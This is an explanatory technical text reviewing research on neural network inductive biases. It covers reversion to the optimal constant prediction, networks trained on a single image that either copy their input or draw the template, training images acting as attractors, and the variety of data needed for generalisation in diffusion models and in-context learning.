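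People normally want a denoiser to be insensitive to small changes in a noisy picture, because most of them are noise. This insensitivity does harm when the training data leave out possibilities that occur in use. The posterior variance in the formula is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the noisy picture, assuming the training distribution is correct. A narrow training set makes this variance too small.

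Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) point out in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* that the identity is exact only for an ideal denoiser, but they still found sensitivity informative in three real image generators trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better pictures had stronger responses along the main directions of their Jacobians, although denoising error alone did not separate the models clearly. They suspect that their smallest model turns all the inputs near a given noisy picture into similar-looking images, a kind of difference that an average error can hide.

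### Networks learn the constant first

Real networks learn in many small steps, and the constant comes early. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to link eight kinds of item to a set of labels, some shared by many items and others by only a few. Early in training, the networks changed their outputs without distinguishing between the inputs, and the average output came very close to the optimal constant solution. Only later did they learn which labels belonged to which item. The researchers saw this in simple linear networks and in convolutional networks given handwritten digits as inputs, and they repeated the result with colour photographs and other loss functions.

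They also proved why this happens in linear networks, provided the data are suitably symmetrical. Many networks contain bias terms, adjustable numbers that a layer adds regardless of the input. A bias term behaves like an extra input that always equals 1. Every training example shares this input, so the examples jointly push the output towards the average answer. This makes the average the strongest pattern linking inputs to answers, and linear networks learn stronger patterns sooner. Starting the bias terms at zero does not prevent the effect.

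Similar inputs can have the same effect as a bias term. Convolutional networks without bias terms still moved towards the constant when they trained on ordinary digits, because pictures of different digits have a lot in common. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, which removed the overlap between classes, the early move towards the constant disappeared. Homogeneous data can therefore lead a network to the constant through the similarity of its inputs, as well as through the small gain from uniform answers.

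Over three days, volunteers learned which plants belonged to which planets in a version of the same task. Early on, they chose the most widely shared plants too readily, as the networks did, and a second group of volunteers did the same. The resemblance is only qualitative, and the experiment cannot show whether this early preference came from similar-looking planets or from something in the learners.

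For most tasks, a network gives the same answer to every input only briefly, because using the input would greatly improve its predictions. This stage should last longer when the training answers are uniform. In the researchers' formula for two-layer linear networks, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long. When the answers differ only slightly, the patterns that distinguish them are weak, and training may stop before the network learns them. This follows from the formula for linear networks, but is only a reasonable guess for larger ones.

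### Unfamiliar inputs bring the constant back

A fully trained network can also return to the constant when given an out-of-distribution input. Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with changes such as noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They also measured the distance between the network's outputs and the optimal constant solution. The less familiar the test data was, the closer the outputs were to the constant, for both image and text models and for three kinds of loss.

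A network that produced smaller numbers on unfamiliar inputs might give the same result under log loss, because equal scores for all labels turn into equal probabilities. Results with one of the three losses rule this out as a full explanation. That loss trains a network to output an estimate and a standard deviation that expresses the estimate's uncertainty. The best constant has a large standard deviation, and the predicted standard deviation grew on less familiar inputs instead of shrinking.

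The evidence supports a trend towards the constant, but the predictions reach it in few of the tests. The distances are averages over whole datasets, and Kang and colleagues say these averages are comparable only when the datasets have a similar mix of answers. In the product-review test, they kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the change larger. This could have favoured reviews the model was already uncertain about.

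Their explanation has two parts:

1. Training tunes each layer to respond to a few combinations of features that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces features that match these combinations less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers.
2. The bias terms do not shrink. When the researchers replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, leaving only the bias terms to act, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

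These effects appeared in networks trained on digits and small photographs, and the same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. A mathematical analysis of simplified networks supports the account. It shows that deep, wide networks can end up with layers that respond almost entirely to one direction and so suppress most unfamiliar features. It also shows that the final bias depends only on the training examples that are hardest for the network to classify. The bias therefore matches the constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the rest.

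Reversion differs from the cautious weighting in the noise example. In that example, the best estimate moves further from the mean as the observation does, though only by a hundredth as much. In Kang and colleagues' networks, the output moves back towards the constant as the input becomes less like the training data. This is a side effect of how the networks store what they have learned. The training loss does not require it, since the loss includes no such inputs.

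### When networks move away from the constant

One of the two exceptions Kang and colleagues report is adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes calculated to make a network fail. These inputs moved a digit classifier's outputs further from the constant and made the signal inside it larger. The researchers suggest that the calculated changes line up with the features the layers respond to most strongly, whereas accidental changes usually do not.

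The other exception is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its outputs towards the constant, but adding specks of random noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the specks activated a shortcut, and inputs that do this need not produce a weak signal.

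Networks that take a single number as input can behave very differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for values between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The result depended on the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its total input. With ReLU, which is flat below zero and a straight line above it, a network continues in a straight line from the edge of its training range, so its error grows without limit. With the S-shaped sigmoid, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, gave about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000.

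Rocha and colleagues reconcile these results with reversion by proposing that the two occur in different settings. They expect divergence in networks that have few input variables, no limit on their output and no normalisation, a step that keeps the signal inside a network at a standard size. They expect a return to the constant when the inputs are high-dimensional, as pictures are, or when something bounds the signal or the output. The number of input variables looks like the most important condition, because Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink in image networks with and without normalisation, and saw reversion in networks whose outputs had no fixed limit. Nobody has yet given a rule for predicting whether a particular network will diverge or revert on a particular input.

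Rocha and colleagues argue that a constant prediction can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion than one that is obviously too large. This is even more true of pictures, since a smooth lunar disc with craters looks like a successful photograph, while a picture full of extreme pixel values would look broken.

### Making the constant a cautious answer

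Since networks often fall back on the constant prediction, Kang and colleagues propose choosing the training objective so that this prediction is safe. They tried this on image classification with an option to abstain. A right label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the score of every option, rather than to name the label, and then chose the option with the highest predicted score.

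With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points on average. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to this prediction will abstain. An ordinary classifier reverts to the label frequencies, which do not include abstaining, so it still guesses a label.

On four image datasets, the two methods scored similarly on familiar pictures. As the pictures became less familiar, the network that predicted scores abstained more often and outscored the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. The researchers do not present this method as the best way to decide when to abstain. Because it depends on reversion, it offers little protection against adversarial inputs or anything else that strengthens the signal.

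Homogeneous data can undo the benefit of letting a model abstain. If one label makes up a share $p$ of the training answers, always choosing it scores $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ points on average, which is more than abstaining scores whenever $p$ is above 80%. On the NIH X-rays, always answering "no pneumonia" would score 0.94 points, so a network that fell back on the best constant answer would give "no pneumonia" for every unfamiliar patient. Abstaining would score higher there only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 82 points instead of 4.

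## What a network learns from a single training image

When every training answer is the same, the optimal constant solution, which gives that answer for every input, makes no error. The simplest way to create this situation is to train a network on one image. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identity Crisis*, and at first expected every network to return that image for any input. Some networks did, but others learned to copy almost any input.

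### One handwritten 7

The training picture was a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. The network received the 7 as its input, and the right answer was the same 7. Training minimised the squared error over two million steps. Two very different rules fit this task perfectly:

- the identity function, which returns whatever picture goes in
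- the constant function, which returns the 7 whatever picture goes in

A network trained to reproduce one image can reach zero training loss by copying whatever picture it is given or by always outputting the training image. Infinitely many other rules also reach zero loss, so what the network does with a new picture depends on its inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues used only architectures that can copy every picture with some simple setting of the weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to copy.

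The trained networks were tested on other digits, blends of two digits, pictures of clothing, geometric patterns and noise, including noise pictures made to resemble the training image, a 7, to a chosen degree. Each output was scored on how closely it matched its input and how closely it matched the 7.

### A copy, an outline or a 7

The experiments compared fully connected networks, in which each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer, with convolutional networks, which reuse their filters at every position. The convolutional filters were usually 5 by 5 pixels. The table shows what each kind of network returned for unfamiliar pictures.

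| Network | Trained on one 7 | Trained on 60,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 layer | noise, unless the input resembles the 7 | copies of digits, but not of other pictures |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | the 7 | copies of digits, but not of other pictures |
| Convolutional, up to about 5 layers | fairly accurate copies with flaws at the borders | copies |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | the edges of shapes in the input | copies |
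| Convolutional, 20 layers | the 7 | copies |

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that networks of up to 10 layers can learn from one example to copy their input, but in their detailed results they describe the copies as fairly accurate only up to about five layers. The bias towards the 7 used for training became clear at around 15 layers. Repeated runs gave the same progression, as did training on a 3 or a 0. When trained on a single small colour photograph of a dog or an aeroplane, shallow convolutional networks again learned to copy their input, while deep ones reproduced the photograph.

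When the training images were more varied, the 20-layer convolutional network stopped reproducing its template. The fully connected networks improved much less. Even after training on 60,000 examples of copying, they could not copy a picture that was not a digit. With only two or three training images, the networks that had always output the 7 produced mixtures of those images, sometimes resembling one of them most.

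The number of parameters does not predict the outcome. A five-layer convolutional network with 1,024 channels (sets of filter outputs) in each hidden layer has about 79 million parameters and learned to copy its input. A 20-layer network with 128 channels has about 7 million and drew the 7. Adding channels to the 20-layer network did not stop it from drawing the 7. Having too few channels caused a different problem. Five-layer networks with three channels often lost the middle of the picture, although two channels are enough in principle to copy a grey picture.

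Zhang and colleagues also tested fully connected networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. These networks strongly tended to copy their input, although deeper ones produced noisier outputs. Networks trained with different optimisation procedures all reproduced the 7 but behaved very differently on other pictures.

### What one layer learns and what it leaves to chance

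For a fully connected network with one layer, Zhang and colleagues worked out the result exactly. The network multiplies the input $x$, a list of pixel values, by a table of weights $W$. Call the training picture $\hat{x}$ and the random initial weights $W_0$. After training, the network computes

$$f(x) = x_{\parallel} + W_0\, x_{\perp}$$

Here $x_{\parallel}$ is the part of the input that is a multiple of the training image, and $x_{\perp}$ is the remainder, which is perpendicular to that image. The network copies $x_{\parallel}$ correctly and passes $x_{\perp}$ through its initial random weights.

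The gradient of the loss is $(W - I)\hat{x}\hat{x}^T$, where $W$ is the network's weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\hat{x}$ is the training image. Each training step changes $W$ by a multiple of this gradient. Multiplying the gradient by any image orthogonal to $\hat{x}$ gives zero, so training doesn't change how the network responds to such an image.

An example with two pixels shows the effect. Let the training picture be $(1, 0)$. The weights before and after training are

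$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The initial weights turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0.2, 0.3)$. Training corrects this by changing only the first column of the weight matrix, because the second pixel was always zero. The test input $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the sum of $(0.6, 0)$, which lies along the training picture, and $(0, 0.8)$. The trained network keeps the first part and turns the second into $(-0.4, 0.08)$, as the initial weights did, so it outputs $(0.2, 0.08)$. It has learned neither to copy its input, which would give $(0.6, 0.8)$, nor to output the template, $(1, 0)$.

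An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so one example determines the network's response in only one of 784 independent directions. Most of an unrelated picture lies in the other 783, which is why the output looks like noise. If all the initial weights were zero, there would be no noise, and the two-pixel network would return $(0.6, 0)$, a dimmer version of its training picture. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same behaviour with several training images. A one-layer linear network that starts from zero turns every input into a combination of those images.

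A convolutional layer gets much more out of the same 7, because it applies one filter to 784 overlapping patches and each patch acts as a small training example. For a grey picture and a single layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the average squared error on new pictures is at most on the order of

$$m(m - r)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of weights in the filter and $r$ is the number of linearly independent patches, meaning patches that are not weighted sums of one another. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights. If the picture contains 25 independent patches, the bound is zero and the layer must copy every picture correctly. One image can therefore supply enough variety for this architecture, but the content matters: adding a blank margin makes the picture larger without lowering the bound.

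The formula also suggests why large filters and small pictures should favour the template. A 29 by 29 filter has 841 weights, more than the 784 patches available, so the bound cannot reach zero. In five-layer networks, outputs became blurrier as the researchers widened the filters from 5 by 5. At 57 by 57, a filter covers the whole picture from any position, and the outputs were strongly biased towards the 7. Shrinking the training picture also increased this bias at a given depth. The theorem covers only one layer, but both trends are consistent with it.

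Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated the effect of sharing weights between positions, using a copying test that Gary Marcus proposed in 1998. They trained one-layer networks, either fully connected or convolutional, to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers, which end in 0, and tested them on the 16 odd ones, which end in 1. Both kinds copied the even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network averaged 12% over 100 runs, because the weights attached to the last input digit had never changed. The convolutional network scored 100%, because the weights it had learned at the other positions also applied to the last one.

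The convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it can compute fewer functions than the fully connected one, and here that restriction ruled out the wrong answers. Sharing weights helps only when the same rule holds at every position, and would be a mistake if each position had its own arbitrary code.

### How a deep network draws the 7

A fully connected network can easily learn to return a 7 for every input, because the bias terms in its last layer can store one number for each pixel. In a convolutional network, a bias term adds the same number at every position, so biases alone can produce only a uniform grey image. To draw a 7, the network has to tell positions apart, and its only fixed reference points are the borders, where each layer pads the image with zeros.

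Zhang and colleagues looked at the layers of the 20-layer network and saw a pattern grow inwards from the borders and become a 7 over the last several layers. The upper half still began to build the 7 when they fed pictures straight into it, skipping the lower half. On pictures larger than the training image, the shape changed smoothly and kept its relation to the corners.

Copying the input would be far simpler, but the information needed for it is hard to use by the time it reaches the upper layers. Random filters smooth a picture a little at each layer, and after about eight untrained layers its shapes were no longer visible. Digits could be classified by comparing their signal at a given layer with the signals from labelled digits, but in the untrained 20-layer network this stopped working after the sixth layer.

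A shallow network preserves enough of the picture for training to link the output to the input. A 14-layer network recovered some of what the random filters had blurred, and output edges. At 20 layers, building the 7 from the borders was apparently easier to learn than recovering the input. The classifier used only a simple measure of similarity, so it may have missed information that survived in another form.

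Vanishing gradients may contribute to this behaviour, but they cannot be the whole cause. In a deep network, the corrections that start at the output can become too small to change the early layers. However, the early layers of the 20-layer network did change, and the same architecture learned to copy when trained on 60,000 images. Fully connected networks already produced outputs biased towards the 7 with three hidden layers, and at that depth the early weights still moved well away from their starting values.

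Deep linear networks give clearer evidence that training itself creates the preference. A stack of linear layers can compute the same functions as a single linear layer, provided none of the layers is too narrow. Yet the deep networks' outputs were strongly biased towards the 7, while the one-layer network produced noise. Gradient descent takes a different path through the weights in each case, so knowing which functions a network can compute is not enough to predict which one it will learn.

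### Training images as attractors

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. With more than one training image, it cannot fit the data by returning a single template, but it can still store each image as a separate template. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) tested for this in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* by repeatedly feeding a trained network's output back in as its next input. A network that copied its input perfectly would leave the picture unchanged, but theirs gradually turned it into one of the training images, after which it stopped changing.

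An image with this property is an attractor, meaning that pictures close enough to it move towards it and settle there. To find attractors, Radhakrishnan and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian at each training image. These eigenvalues describe how much the network stretches or shrinks small departures from the image in particular directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, the departures die out over repeated passes and the image is an attractor. Every eigenvalue is 1 for the identity function and 0 for a constant function, so a network with an attractor can do anything from nearly copying its input to producing the same image every time, depending on how quickly it pulls pictures in.

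The main demonstration used 500 colour photographs from ImageNet, each 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers trained a fully connected network with a depth of 10 until its error was below $10^{-8}$, then confirmed that all 500 photographs passed the eigenvalue test. They then started the loop from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 noise pictures and found no attractors other than the training images, though other networks in the study did have extra attractors. Damaged training photographs usually returned to their originals, but a few settled on a different training photograph with similar content.

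The researchers proved that a single training example becomes an attractor in a network with one hidden layer, under particular starting weights and suitable activation functions. The only eigenvalue that can differ from zero is

$$\lambda = \frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)}$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, $\phi'$ is its slope and $v$ is the total input to each hidden unit after training. With two sigmoid units whose weights start at 1, training ends at $v \approx 0.929$ and $\lambda \approx 0.263$, so each pass shrinks a small error to about a quarter of its size. The paper also shows that infinitely many other weights fit the example without making it an attractor. Fitting the data is therefore not enough to produce one, and training has to select the right kind of solution.

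Depth again strengthened memorisation. Among fully connected networks with 512 units per layer, trained on 100 MNIST images, a network with one hidden layer stored none of the images as attractors, one with 11 layers stored 24, and one with 31 layers stored 99. The optimiser also affected how many were stored. With another set of 100 images and the same ReLU architecture, ordinary gradient descent stored 28 and RMSprop stored 97.

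Some networks reproduce a training image in a single pass, without having their output fed back in. In the 2019 paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a 14-layer fully connected network on 20 MNIST digits, and it turned arbitrary pictures into one of those digits. A convolutional network trained on ten small colour photographs did the same with its photographs. In these networks, the input affects only which training image comes out.

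A network can score well on new images and still have attractors. The same researchers trained a seven-layer network on 50,000 MNIST digits, and its average squared error was 0.0012 on the training images and 0.0016 on new ones. It copied unseen digits almost perfectly in one pass, but repeated passes turned some of them into training images. An ordinary test makes only one pass, so it would not reveal the stored images.

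### How far the output can reach into the input

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that convolutional networks store whole images under narrower conditions, generally when the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given unit, covers the entire picture. For linear networks with 3 by 3 filters, their 2019 paper proves that memorising arbitrary pictures $s$ pixels wide takes at least $s - 1$ layers, however many filters each layer has. Projecting an input onto a stored picture generally requires every input pixel to affect every output pixel, which is impossible with fewer layers.

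This is only a minimum, and even eight layers were too few to memorise two pictures of 3 by 3 pixels. Downsampling, in which a layer shrinks the picture before passing it on, greatly reduces the depth required. By a similar count, the networks of Zhang and colleagues, which used 5 by 5 filters, need 14 layers to connect opposite sides of a 28-pixel picture. That is close to the depth at which they began to output the 7. The match is suggestive, but the theorem does not cover these networks because they were not linear.

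Image generators trained on one photograph provide a more direct comparison. *SinDiffusion* (2022) tests four networks of similar capacity but different receptive field sizes. It reports that a standard generator, whose receptive field covers the whole image, reproduces the photograph. A patch-sized field produced new arrangements of the same scene, while a very small one lost the scene's structure. *SinFusion* (2022) also reports that a standard generator returned only the crops it was trained on. It attributes this to the receptive field and removes the layers that widen it most. Both results suggest that a designer can discourage a model from memorising the whole image by narrowing its receptive field, without collecting a second image, provided that the task calls for variations on local texture.

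### From one toy image to ordinary training

In copying, unlike photo enhancement, the input always contains the complete answer, so returning a template is plainly a failure. Even an ideal enhancer, given a blurred Moon, has to supply the small craters from its prior. The single-image experiments show that a network can return a template even when the input contains the complete answer. They cannot show how strongly a phone's network is biased towards a template, because that depends on its architecture, training method and data.

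Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, analysed very wide networks with sigmoid units. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds a quarter, so each extra layer makes the untrained network less sensitive to its input. They argue that training a deep network on one example barely changes this sensitivity, so the output stays almost constant around the example, which helps to explain the template that Zhang and colleagues saw.

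With several examples, whether attractors form depends on the scale of the pixel values. Small values use only the middle of the sigmoid, which is nearly a straight line, so a two-layer network behaves like a linear one and may form no attractors. Larger values reach the curved parts, and attractors appear. The two-pixel example shows why a linear network fails. Feeding its output $(0.2, 0.08)$ back in gives $(0.16, 0.008)$, then $(0.156, 0.0008)$. The sequence settles near $(0.156, 0)$, a dim version of the training picture, because one eigenvalue is exactly 1 and nothing restores the lost brightness. Jiang and Pehlevan conclude that training on a single example is not enough to explain the bias of neural networks in general.

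Later work has found attractors in more ordinary autoencoders, where they need not be training images. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, trained 30 convolutional autoencoders whose bottlenecks compress each picture to between 2 and 512 numbers. With bottlenecks of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images and the networks copied new pictures less well. Wider bottlenecks produced better copies and attractors less like particular training images. The narrow networks memorised because their bottlenecks were too tight, whereas the networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues had capacity to spare, so surplus parameters are not the only reason a network learns a template. Fumero and colleagues also followed one network through training and found a single attractor at the start and many later. The single attractor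 resembles the early constant stage that Rubruck and colleagues observed.

But memorisation does not always produce a recognisable template. A small denoiser can store its training pictures directly in its weights, as *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) shows with five faces. By contrast, in *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on randomly labelled images, starting from different initial weights. The networks learned the same labels but disagreed about new images, unlike networks that had learned a general rule. Their answers on new images depended on their initial weights, much as the one-layer network's noise did.

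## How much variety it takes to stop memorising

Training on a single picture is the extreme case of uniform data. Other researchers have gradually added variety to find when a network stops reproducing its training data and begins to handle new cases. With pictures of faces, the change came between 100 and 100,000 pictures. With simple prediction tasks, it began at about 64 tasks and was complete at tens of thousands. These figures also depend on the size of the network, the length of training and how widely the examples are spread.

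### How a denoiser generates pictures

At the core of a diffusion model, the type of image generator used in many of these experiments, is a denoiser. Engineers add random noise to a training picture and train a network, with squared error, to recover the original, at every noise level from faint to overwhelming. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little way towards the denoiser's estimate. The direction of each move is called the score. For a noisy picture $y$, a clean picture $x$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

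$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{E[x|y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

The term $E[x|y]$ is the best estimate of the clean picture, again a weighted average of the candidates. If the only candidates are the training pictures, the nearest one has nearly all the weight at low noise, and the process ends on that picture. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) works through this calculation and concludes that a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce its training data. Real generators produce new pictures because their networks do not reach that minimum loss.

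### From one face to 100,000

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At each size, they trained two denoisers on sets with no picture in common, then used both to generate images from the same starting noise.

With up to 100 training faces, each of the two networks produced a near copy of a face from its own training set, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the pictures in either training set.

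The denoising errors changed in the same way. With 1 or 10 training faces, the error on new faces was large and did not depend on how much noise the researchers added. These networks returned something they had learned even when the input was almost clean, much like the networks that drew a 7 for every input. With 100,000 training faces, the errors on training faces and new faces were essentially equal.

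The agreement between the two networks is stronger evidence than equal average errors, because neither network could have copied the shared face from its own training set. But both sets came from the same collection, so the networks could share a bias from it, and their agreement does not show that the answer is right.

### Inferring a task from examples in the prompt

The face experiment increases the number of pictures and their variety together. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In-context learning is when a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

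Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each made of eight random inputs $x$ and an answer $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. Here $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each input multiplied by the matching number in $w$. The transformer had to predict the answer for the next $x$. During training, $w$ always came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks, but the inputs and noise were new every time. The researchers could therefore change $M$ while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

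For a model that has memorised the $M$ training tasks, the best estimate of $w$ is

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training task, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $E_i$ is the sum of task $i$'s squared errors on the examples in the prompt. This memorising estimator averages the training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. No other estimator has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

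With only one training task, the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal, so $p_1 = 1$ and $\hat{w} = w^{(1)}$. The estimator returns that task even if every example in the prompt contradicts it. Its answer still varies with the new $x$, so the template here is a rule rather than a fixed output.

With a second training task, the prompt affects the estimate, but only by helping to choose between the two tasks. Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 2 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. The prompt gives one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, from a new task whose true number is 3. The training tasks have squared errors of 1 and 16 on this example, so their weights are proportional to $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-32}$. The estimate is therefore almost exactly 2, and more examples like this one only bring it closer to 2.

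A general solution would allow for every possible task. When the tasks follow a normal distribution, the best such solution is ridge regression, a standard method that fits $w$ to the examples and shrinks the result slightly towards zero. In the one-number case, where the true value is 3, it estimates 2.4 from the single example and 2.95 from 16 copies of it.

Raventós and colleagues compared their trained transformers with both estimators and found two separate points of change:

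| Model | What happens | Number of training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | performance closely matches the memorising estimator | up to about 64 |
| 8 layers | extra training data begins to favour ridge regression | between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| 4 layers | extra training data begins to favour ridge regression | between 2,048 and 4,096 |

Between 64 tasks and the upper threshold, the 8-layer model did better on new tasks than the memorising estimator but worse than ridge regression. The researchers also tested it on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model did no better on these than the memorising estimator, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression. It also beat a version of the memorising estimator that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so an imprecise memory of the tasks cannot explain its success.

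More data of the same kind can help or harm a model, depending on how varied the data already is. Below the upper threshold, adding sequences from the same tasks made the model more like the memorising estimator, which hurts it on new tasks. Above the threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression.

The thresholds also depended on the set-up. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold for the 8-layer model but made it somewhat less accurate. Adding layers or widening the internal representation raised the threshold for the 4-layer model, while widening the 8-layer model had no effect. In tests that included a 12-layer model, the threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of $w$, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 numbers to about 65,000 for 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to fill the space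 of possibilities, which is exponential in the length of $w$.

### Why there is a threshold

A network can learn something other than the memorising estimator, even though that estimator has the lowest training loss. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied why in a small transformer. They found that the speed of learning mattered, rather than whether the network ran out of room to store the tasks.

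In one experiment, a network was trained on $K$ items, each a list of random numbers with one of two labels assigned at random. Each prompt showed 100 items with their labels and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could answer by memorising every item's label or by finding the matching item in the prompt, but only the second method works on new items. The network memorised when $K$ was far below about 10,000 and learned to use the prompt when $K$ was far above that.

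Different parts of the network memorise answers and use the prompt, but both learn from the same loss. As one part gets better at the task, the loss falls, leaving less error for the other part to learn from. Memorised exceptions had a similar effect in the cows and camels example. If memorisation finishes first, the network never learns to use the prompt.

The time needed to memorise grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn to use the prompt grew in proportion to the prompt's length, $N$. The threshold $K^*$ is the number of items at which the two times are equal, so

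$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Nguyen and Reddy found that the threshold grows with prompt length to the power of 1.41, so doubling the length raises the threshold about 2.7 times. A fixed limit on storage would not explain this growth. The memorising part of the network also had enough capacity for every dataset they tried, up to 50,000 items.

Nguyen and Reddy's theory also predicts that, near the threshold, whether a network learns to use the prompt depends on chance, because the time it needs to learn this depends exponentially on one of its random starting weights. They trained about 250 networks with close to 10,000 items. Some learned to use the prompt fairly early and others never did, with few in between. A single training run near a threshold is therefore weak evidence about the data. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks.

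Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold by the complexity of the two solutions. A memorising solution has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added, while the general solution stays the same size. The researchers assume that networks prefer simpler solutions at first and give more weight to the training loss as evidence builds up. After $T$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the preference for memorising is

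$$\eta = \gamma\, T^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - C(M)$$

$\Delta L(M)$ is how much lower the memorising solution's training loss is than the general solution's, and $C(M)$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the evidence builds up. A positive $\eta$ favours memorising and a negative one favours the general solution. Adding tasks raises the penalty. It also shrinks the loss advantage, because a large enough collection of stored tasks gives nearly the same answers as the general solution.

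They tested the formula on regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. Complexity can't be computed exactly, so they estimated it from the compressed size of each solution's code and data. With three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted their transformers' outputs across a range of training times and numbers of tasks, including combinations not used for fitting. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. This is good evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity, though they assumed that compressed size reflects how hard a solution is for a transformer to learn.

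The two theories are compatible, since a solution that has more to store usually takes longer to learn. Both fit the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues saw in larger versions of their small model. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and their fitted penalty for complexity fell as width grew.

### Memorisation can come back

In the formula, the complexity penalty stays fixed during training while the loss term keeps growing. A network can therefore learn the general solution first and lose it later. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this in all three tasks at middling numbers of training tasks. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the change:

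$$T^* = \left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The training time before memorisation returns grows faster than the number of tasks, and measurements on the urn task were consistent with this. Doubling the number of tasks would therefore more than double that time.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. This conflicts with the finding of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the general solution. But Wurgaft and colleagues used the urn task, not the regression experiment, in which the 4-layer model showed no such drift over two million steps. Both results fit the formula, because if the memorising and general solutions give almost the same answers, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the return to memorising could take longer than anyone would train. In Nguyen and Reddy's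 network, the ability to use the prompt faded only when weight decay was stronger on the part that used the prompt than on the part that memorised.

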